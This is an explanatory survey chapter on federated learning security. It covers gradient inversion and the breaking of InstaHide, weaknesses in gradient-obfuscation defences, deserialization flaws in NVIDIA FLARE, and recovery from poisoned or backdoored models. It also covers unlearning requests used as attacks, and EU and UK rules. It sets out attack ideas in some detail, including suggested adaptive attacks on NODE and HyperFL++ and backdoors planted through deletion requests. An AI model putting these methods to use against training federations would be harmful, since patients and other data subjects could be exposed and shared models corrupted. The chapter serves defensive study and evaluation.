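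Huang and colleagues knew that mixing alone was not secure. If someone mixed a private image with three from a public collection of a million, an attacker could compare the mixture with each public image in turn, which takes only a million comparisons, instead of trying all of the more than 10¹⁷ possible combinations. The random signs were meant to block this shortcut, and they argued that an attacker would then have to solve a very hard computational problem. They did not claim that the method was as strong as standard encryption, and they published a set of disguised images for others to attack.

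InstaHide won a Bell Labs Prize. In the same year, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge. It contained 5,000 disguised images made from 100 originals, and they recovered nearly identical copies of all 100:

1. They dropped the sign of every pixel. If the mixture is (0.2, 0.3, −0.2), any choice of signs leaves the absolute values (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), so the signs had hidden very little.
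2. They trained a neural network to tell whether two disguised images shared an original.
3. They used its answers to group the disguised images by original.
4. They treated each group as a set of noisy equations for the missing pixels and solved them.

This attack worked without searching through combinations of public images. Mixing more images together made the attack stronger, presumably because each original then appeared in more mixtures. Carlini and colleagues developed another method, for attackers who know the public collection, that usually works on a single disguised image. They also found that the program's random-number generator was predictable enough to reveal the originals, so the code would have leaked them even with a sound design.

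They then proved that no such disguise can be both useful for training and as private as encryption. For any useful scheme, an attacker can choose two datasets that differ in one record and do slightly better than guessing at telling which one the client disguised. The proven advantage is inversely proportional to the number of records, so with 10,000 records it may be tiny. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out disguises with differential privacy (DP), which also allows a small advantage. InstaHide failed far more badly in practice than the theorem implies. Huang and colleagues later added a footnote to say that their security analysis might need revision.

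### Altered gradients

Many defences against gradient inversion alter the update before the client sends it, for example by deleting the smallest entries, rounding values or adding noise. Yue, Jin and colleagues warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) that these steps protect less than they seem to. They reconstructed images from such gradients and argued that nobody should count on compression to also protect privacy.

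Later results support them. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested several defences on chest X-rays. The table shows how similar the reconstructed images were to the originals, with 1 meaning identical.

| Defence | Zhu and colleagues' attack (2019) | Geiping and colleagues' attack (2020) | CI-Net (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
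| None | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Soteria | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary pruning | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Gradient dropout | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| NODE, Ren and Zhang's own | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Soteria, a 2021 defence that masks part of the last layer's gradient, was described as a "provable defense" in the title of the paper that introduced it. It stopped both older attacks but had no effect on CI-Net, which uses a neural network to generate plausible images. CI-Net is a general attack and was not designed specifically to defeat Soteria.

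These tests favoured the attacker because the network used sigmoid activations, which leak more than the usual kind, and each client took a single training step. The scores are therefore better for comparing defences than for estimating the risk in a real federation. On larger photographs from ImageNet, Soteria did reduce CI-Net's score, from 0.65 to 0.07, and ordinary pruning reduced it to 0.11.

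### What can go wrong with a proof

Athalye and colleagues left defences with proofs out of their audit. A new attack cannot invalidate a proof of differential privacy, so if Google implemented it correctly for its Spanish keyboard model, then in ten years an attacker will still be able to identify at most 15% of the devices that took part in training, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

However, a proof's guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold. The attacks on Krum when clients hold different data, and on secure aggregation when the server sends clients different models, exploited situations that broke those assumptions and did not require a mistake in the mathematics.

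Operators can also report the wrong ε, for example by quoting the value for one training run after twelve runs on the same people's data. The code may also differ from what the proof describes. Auditors can look for such errors by training many models with and without a chosen record, then running a membership test on them. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test should find at most 2.7% of members. If it reliably finds 20%, the true ε is at least ln(20/1) ≈ 3.0, higher than the claimed 1.

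In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used a membership test to audit an open-source program for private training. Its developers had claimed ε = 0.21, but the audit showed the true value was at least 2.79. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raises the maximum share of training examples an attacker could identify from 1.2% to about 16%. An audit of this kind can disprove a privacy claim, but passing it does not prove the claim, because the membership test may have been too weak to reveal a leak.

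### Two defences from November 2026

Designers still publish defences without adaptive tests. Ren and Zhang's NODE adds noise at right angles to the gradient, so that training still moves in roughly the right direction. The operator chooses the cosine of the angle between the original and altered gradients, for example 0.1. Ren and Zhang tested NODE against five published attacks, the newest from 2025, but none of these was designed to defeat NODE.

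When the cosine between the altered and original gradients is 0.1, the altered gradient is always exactly ten times as long as the original. An adaptive attacker could therefore search for an image whose gradient is a tenth as long as the altered one and has a cosine of 0.1 with it. Standard gradient matching searches for an image that reproduces the altered gradient, which even the true image does not do. Nobody has reported trying the better-informed search, so it is unknown whether it would recover images.

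The fixed length also undermines Ren and Zhang's claim that NODE provides the same DP guarantee as ordinary noise. Suppose a client's gradient has a length of 5 without a certain patient and 5.2 with her. The server receives a gradient of length 50 or 52, so an attacker who knows the other records and can calculate both lengths can always tell whether she took part, which DP is supposed to prevent. The proof also assumes that no record's gradient is longer than a fixed multiple of the average gradient's length. This assumption is likely to fail late in training, because individual gradients can cancel out, as when +3 and −3 average to zero.

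The other defence, HyperFL++, changes what clients share. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each client trains a hypernetwork, a network that generates most of the weights of the client's actual model. The client sends only the hypernetwork. It keeps its final classification layer and its embedding, a private list of numbers from which the hypernetwork generates the weights.

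Guo and colleagues tested this defence on 50 images against a single attack, published by Geiping and colleagues in 2020. On small photographs, the similarity score fell from 0.64 without a defence to 0.28 with it. Guo and colleagues also argued that a tailored attack, which would have to recover the embedding and then the image, was infeasible because the server doesn't know the final layer, but they did not try one.

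Their argument may understate the attacker's chances. The hypernetwork is fully connected, and dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient reveals the input to such a layer. Here that input is the embedding, which is the same for every record, so a large batch would not obscure it. If the layer has biases and the client sends a single gradient, the server might recover the embedding without knowing the final layer. The server would still have to reconstruct the image, and the many local steps clients took in the tests would make both tasks harder.

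### When it is unclear whether a defence has failed

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers are losing the ability to tell whether the field is making progress. In the audits of image classifiers, an attacker could change each pixel by up to a stated amount and succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Research on language models has no comparably clear limit on what an attacker may write, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. If researchers could not test defences reliably on image classifiers, they may do worse on language models.

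Gradient inversion has a milder version of the same problem, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure a successful reconstruction. When Ren and Zhang ran CI-Net against Soteria on small photographs, the defence considerably lowered one standard similarity score, from 0.99 to 0.41. Another similarity measure showed no benefit, with a score of 0.98 without Soteria and 0.99 with it.

### Which defences age

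Defences become outdated fastest when they leave the private information in place and only make it harder to extract. InstaHide's disguised images still contained the originals, and a pruned gradient keeps its largest entries. Attackers can then recover the information with a better method, more computing power or a better idea of what the data look like, all of which tend to become available over time. Rules for filtering updates become outdated because attackers can read them and search for harmful updates that pass. Trusted hardware becomes less secure as physical attacks get cheaper.

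Adversarial training has lasted better, perhaps because it trains the model against strong attacks instead of hiding the gradient from attackers. But it was never claimed to give complete protection, and it isn't guaranteed to withstand a stronger attack.

A correctly implemented differential privacy (DP) guarantee does not weaken over time, so the claim that no fixed defence is enough is too strong if it includes such guarantees. However, operators often accept loose limits on privacy loss, so later attacks could extract more information than current ones without breaking the guarantee.

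## How deployed systems are patched, repaired and regulated

Engineers can usually repair faulty software by finding and correcting the faulty lines. A poisoned model is harder to repair because its weights contain no such lines. Nobody can take back data that an attacker has already copied.

### Flaws in the software

Many operators build their federations on a framework, a ready-made program that handles communication and averaging. NVIDIA has had to fix the same kind of flaw twice in its open-source framework, NVIDIA FLARE.

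Machines in a federation send each other models and updates as strings of bytes, from which the receiver rebuilds the objects. FLARE used Python's Pickle format, in which a message can contain instructions that run during rebuilding. An attacker on the network could therefore run code on the receiving machine without an account. Ecosyste.ms' *NVFLARE unsafe deserialization due to Pickle* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) dates the public notice to 29 August 2022.

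There was no workaround, so operators had to install version 2.1.4, which replaced Pickle with the MessagePack format. MessagePack supports fewer kinds of object, so some operators also had to change their own programs to convert unsupported objects before sending them.

The new code, a component called FOBS, had a similar flaw. According to NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), a malicious message could make FOBS rebuild untrusted data, which might again let an attacker run code. The severity score of 8.8 is for an attacker who already has basic access, as a participant normally would. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) describes a flaw in FLARE's management dashboard that an attacker could use without logging in. Version 2.7.2 fixed these two flaws and one other, according to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 28 April. A day later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known attacks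 using CVE-2026-24186 or CVE-2026-24178.

An intruder who can run code on a hospital's machine may be able to read patient records directly instead of reconstructing them from model updates. Secure aggregation and differential privacy don't prevent this, so an operator who uses both but runs an old version of the framework may still have its data stolen.

Shao, Gao and colleagues (2023) collected 1,119 bugs from the public records of 17 frameworks for *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks*. The total shows that these frameworks need regular maintenance, like other software, but not how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, because the study counted bugs of all kinds.

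### Keys, hardware and filters

An operator can replace a stolen key and reject anything signed with the old one, but some flaws in trusted execution environments may require new processors. Changing the aggregation rule is often easier, because the operator only has to update the server unless the new rule requires proofs from the clients.

A new filter protects only later rounds, and attackers can adapt to it. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a client that behaves honestly until it has a good reputation, attacks for a while, then behaves honestly again to recover its reputation. This pattern may get the client past a filter based on participants' past behaviour, and makes it harder to find out later which rounds were poisoned.

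### Why weights are harder to patch

The fraud detector with the weights (1, −2, 3) let through a fraudulent payment with the inputs (0.9, 1.1, 0.3) because its score, −0.4, was below zero. The bank could raise the first weight to 1.5. The payment would then score 1.35 − 2.2 + 0.9 = 0.05, and the bank would block it. But the bank would also block an honest payment with the inputs (1, 1, 0.2), because its score would rise from −0.4 to 0.1.

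Each of a neural network's millions of weights can affect many answers, so an operator who changes some of them to remove a backdoor has to test the whole model again, including on rare cases.

The repaired model also has to reach everyone who uses the old one. A phone may be offline for weeks, and a company that has left the federation may keep its last copy. The server can reject updates based on old weights, but it cannot make a client delete those weights, so a backdoor in them continues to work wherever they are still used.

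### Returning to an earlier model or retraining

If the server knows when the attack began, it can restore the last clean model and continue training without the attacker. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the server usually doesn't know this. It therefore risks keeping some of the damage by going back too few rounds, or losing honest training by going back too many.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes Crab, a method that estimates how far to roll back a poisoned model. During training, the server stores the models from selected rounds and the updates of the clients that contributed most to them. Once someone has identified the malicious clients, the server estimates how much they influenced each stored model, picks a suitable one and continues from there with the remaining clients. If the server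 never stored a malicious client's updates, Crab treats that client's influence as negligible. This may leave a backdoor in place, because a small update can plant one while barely affecting the rest of the model.

The most thorough repair is to remove the malicious clients and retrain from scratch. This takes as much work as the original training, and the remaining clients have to be available and willing to take part again. It also works only if the operator has found all the attackers, since any it missed can poison the new model too.

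### Estimating what honest clients would have sent

FedRecover also restarts training from the beginning, but the server estimates most of the clients' updates instead of asking for them. To do this, the server needs a record of every earlier model and every client's updates.

The server cannot simply reuse the old updates, because clients calculated them at weights that the attackers had influenced. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting models did little better than guess. FedRecover therefore corrects each old update for the difference between the old weights and the new ones:

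$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here ḡ is the update that client i sent in round t, w̄ is the model at that time, and ŵ is the model in round t of the repair. H̃ estimates how quickly the client's gradient changes as the weights change.

In the taxi model without a bias, the 1 km trip for 3 euros had a gradient of −4 at w = 1. Suppose the weight is 1.5 in the same round of the repair. The gradient for this trip rises by 2 for every increase of 1 in w, so the server estimates −4 + 2 × 0.5 = −3, which is exactly what the client would have sent. In a neural network, the rate of change varies, so the estimate contains an error that can grow over many rounds.

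To limit the error, the server requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate looks unusually large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule comes to 222 rounds, so each client avoids about 89% of the work.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. The attackers had planted a backdoor that worked every time. After either FedRecover or full retraining, the backdoor worked in 1% of cases and the model got 7% of ordinary digits wrong. FedRecover saved clients an average of 88% of the work of full retraining.

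The saving depends on how the clients would have retrained. The 88% figure is for clients that would process one small batch per round. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimated model stays close to a retrained one, but the proof applies only to a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. The evidence for neural networks therefore comes from experiments.

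### A less favourable test

In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared FedRecover with other methods, including their own, FAUN. They used the same handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The table gives accuracy and backdoor success in per cent, and shows both times where they differed between the two attacks.

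| Method | Accuracy after untargeted poisoning | Accuracy after a backdoor attack | Backdoor success | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 790 and 744 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 91.8 | 1.1 | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.8 | 376 and 338 |
| Full retraining | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining and produced a less accurate model. They measured the total time, which presumably includes the server's calculations, whereas Cao and colleagues had counted only the rounds in which clients have to work. FedRecover may therefore still save phones a lot of work, even if the repair takes longer. The clients in this test also made five passes through their data per round, so their updates were not the single gradients that FedRecover's formula assumes.

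FAUN continues from the poisoned model, which explains much of its speed. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates, then uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby update that would do even more harm. It subtracts these harmful updates for ten rounds while the honest clients continue to train, then runs forty rounds of ordinary training.

The published formulas do not match this explanation. As printed, they move the model in the most harmful direction, but undoing the attack would require the opposite. This may be a misprint. If it is not, FAUN may work by damaging the model so much that honest training then overwrites the backdoor.

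Zhao and colleagues also started every rival method from scratch, although Crab was designed to continue from an earlier model. The backdoors used simple triggers, such as a white square in a corner, so the results are weak evidence about attacks designed to survive a repair.

### Repairs that depend on stored updates

FedRecover and FAUN both require the updates that individual clients sent, which secure aggregation hides. An operator who wants this kind of repair must either give up secure aggregation or store the updates inside trusted hardware.

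Cao and colleagues concede that keeping the clients' updates may create an additional risk if someone breaks into the server after training. The intruder would find every update that every client sent, as well as the finished model, and could try to reconstruct training data from those updates.

Cao and colleagues estimate that the archive would take up about 100 terabytes for a small image network and a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. A network with five million weights, stored at four bytes each, would need about 2,000 terabytes for the same number of clients and rounds.

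*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes dividing training into windows and rebuilding only the windows in which the server detects malicious clients. Clients send real updates for the first few rounds of a window, and the server estimates the rest. This reduces the work, but the server still has to keep individual updates.

Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data needs no archive. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and the model made many more errors when those examples did not resemble the clients' data.

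### Deletion requests as an attack

Unlearning means removing a client's or a record's influence from a model. Operators may also have to do this for honest people, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Attackers can misuse unlearning.

In *FedMUA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of several banks that train a credit-rating model together. A dishonest bank wants the model to reject a rival's customer. It finds which of its own training records most influence the customer's rating, makes them more like the customer's and asks the server to unlearn them. The server removes more knowledge about people like the customer than it should, and the rating drops. Chen and colleagues report an 80% success rate with only 0.3% malicious unlearning requests.

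One proposed defence shrinks unusually large updates, because malicious requests produced much larger updates than normal in the early rounds. As with other size limits, an attacker could try to stay below the threshold.

Checking that the records in a deletion request were really used in training does not stop every attack. *BadFU* (2025) describes an attack in which a client trains on data that contains a backdoor and on other examples that keep it inactive. The client then asks the server to delete only those other examples, all of which it really used, and their deletion activates the backdoor.

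Outside federated learning, *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines requests to delete data that was never in the training set. These requests used slightly altered copies of real training images. None of six verification methods could filter them out without also rejecting many honest requests. The problem is probably harder in a federation, where the server cannot see the clients' records.

Attackers can also interfere with a repair someone else has started. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) presents an attack in which malicious clients send subtly altered updates during unlearning, so that the model keeps what it was supposed to forget. *FedUP* (2025) warns that malicious clients could keep triggering unlearning until the model can no longer train properly. An operator can limit how often it runs unlearning, but a strict limit would delay legitimate deletions.

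### What no update can undo

A security patch to FLARE stops future intruders from using the flaw, but it cannot retrieve records that an earlier intruder copied. Retraining the model without a patient's data also does not undo the leak if someone has already reconstructed her record from a model update.

Anyone who kept an old model can still run membership tests on it. OpenAI and Google could make the 2024 extraction attack harder to repeat, but they could not have retrieved a layer someone had already extracted.

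The main argument for prevention is that some damage cannot be repaired. An operator can often restore a poisoned model's accuracy, but wrong decisions made in the meantime may have done lasting harm. Leaked training data cannot be made private again, so noise, clipping and access limits have to be in place before the first update leaves a client.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not prescribe particular techniques or mention federated learning.

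The wording of the EU AI Act fits federated learning imperfectly. In the Act, "model poisoning" means tampering with pretrained components, while researchers also use the term for malicious updates from clients. Article 15 requires resilience against attacks by "unauthorised third parties", but a malicious client may be an authorised member of the federation. A regulator would probably still expect a provider to deal with such an obvious risk.

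These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Many federations will not be affected. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not financial fraud detection. A keyboard's word predictor is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A hospital model such as the Swedish one could be high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device.

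The Act can also complicate repairs, because a provider that substantially modifies a system must reassess whether it complies, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original assessment. Providers who expect to retrain or restore earlier models should therefore describe those procedures in that assessment.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with updates more directly. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

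The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must generally supply security updates free of charge and distribute them securely. Where technically feasible, they must keep security updates separate from feature updates, so customers can install a fix without accepting other changes.

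The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to software that a group of hospitals writes only for its own use, medical devices covered by their own EU regulation, or free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that sells a product built on an open-source framework still has to deal with vulnerabilities in that framework. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a backdoor in a product's weights might count as one, although this interpretation is untested.

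### Voluntary standards

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Under the code, developers should provide security updates where possible, tell operators about them and treat a major update as a new version that needs security testing again. Retesting suits trained models because even a small change can alter unrelated behaviour. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification (TS 104 223) and later a European standard (EN 304 223) on the code. All three are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

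In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks and defences but imposes no duties. It warns that current defences have limits and that improving one property, such as robustness, can reduce another, such as accuracy. An operator who follows all the available advice therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept.

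### Who is responsible in a federation

The AI Act places most duties on a system's provider. This is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. If one company runs the server and sells the finished model, it is probably the provider. If five hospitals build a model together and each uses it under its own name, each might be a provider. The Act has no special category for joint training.

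The Cyber Resilience Act places the main responsibility on the manufacturer. A hospital that only uses a purchased system is a customer, but it still has to install the updates. Under the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They have to agree who does what, but patients can exercise their rights against any of them.

Before an attack happens, members of a federation need to agree on who may exclude a participant, who can order a return to an earlier model, who pays for retraining and how quickly everyone must install a fix. A member that delays installing a fix can leave the others exposed, because the server accepts its model updates and sends it every new model.

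### What practitioners do

The available surveys are small and cover machine learning in general. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports a study with 12 participants, seven of whom said they actively kept up with security developments through sources such as online courses, blogs and research papers. The researchers found no evidence that company policies followed good security practice for attacks on machine learning, but the sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

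*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners considered security important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, including poisoning and evasion. The paper also notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, and that too little research covers systems after deployment.

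These surveys do not show how quickly operators of federated systems install security updates. Known flaws in frameworks may remain open in deployed systems after official fixes are released.

### The risks of frequent updates

Someone who takes control of an update system can use it to attack every machine that installs its updates. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a signed update to SolarWinds' Orion network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The signature proved that the update came from SolarWinds but not that it was safe.

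Federated learning clients already accept new weights, and often a training program, in every round, so postponing security updates would hardly reduce their exposure to harmful updates and would leave known flaws open. Operators can lower the risk by requiring a second organisation to approve each update, trying it on a few clients first and keeping the previous version available. But these steps delay urgent fixes, and an attacker who sees the corrected code may work out the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

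Unlike fixing a program or replacing a key, retraining on the same people's data also uses up the privacy budget. FedRecover might use less of the budget than full retraining if clients add noise to their updates before sending them, since the server can reuse an already protected update without revealing more. It would still need fresh updates in about a tenth of the rounds, and the noise could make its estimates too inaccurate. Cao and colleagues' tests did not include privacy noise.

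Operators can install software fixes as soon as they have checked them, but they have more reason to hesitate before retraining a model. If a poisoned model gives slightly worse word suggestions, waiting for data from new clients may be better than retraining on the old clients' data. If a poisoned diagnostic model misses serious illnesses, hospitals should stop using it immediately, even if a repaired version will take months.
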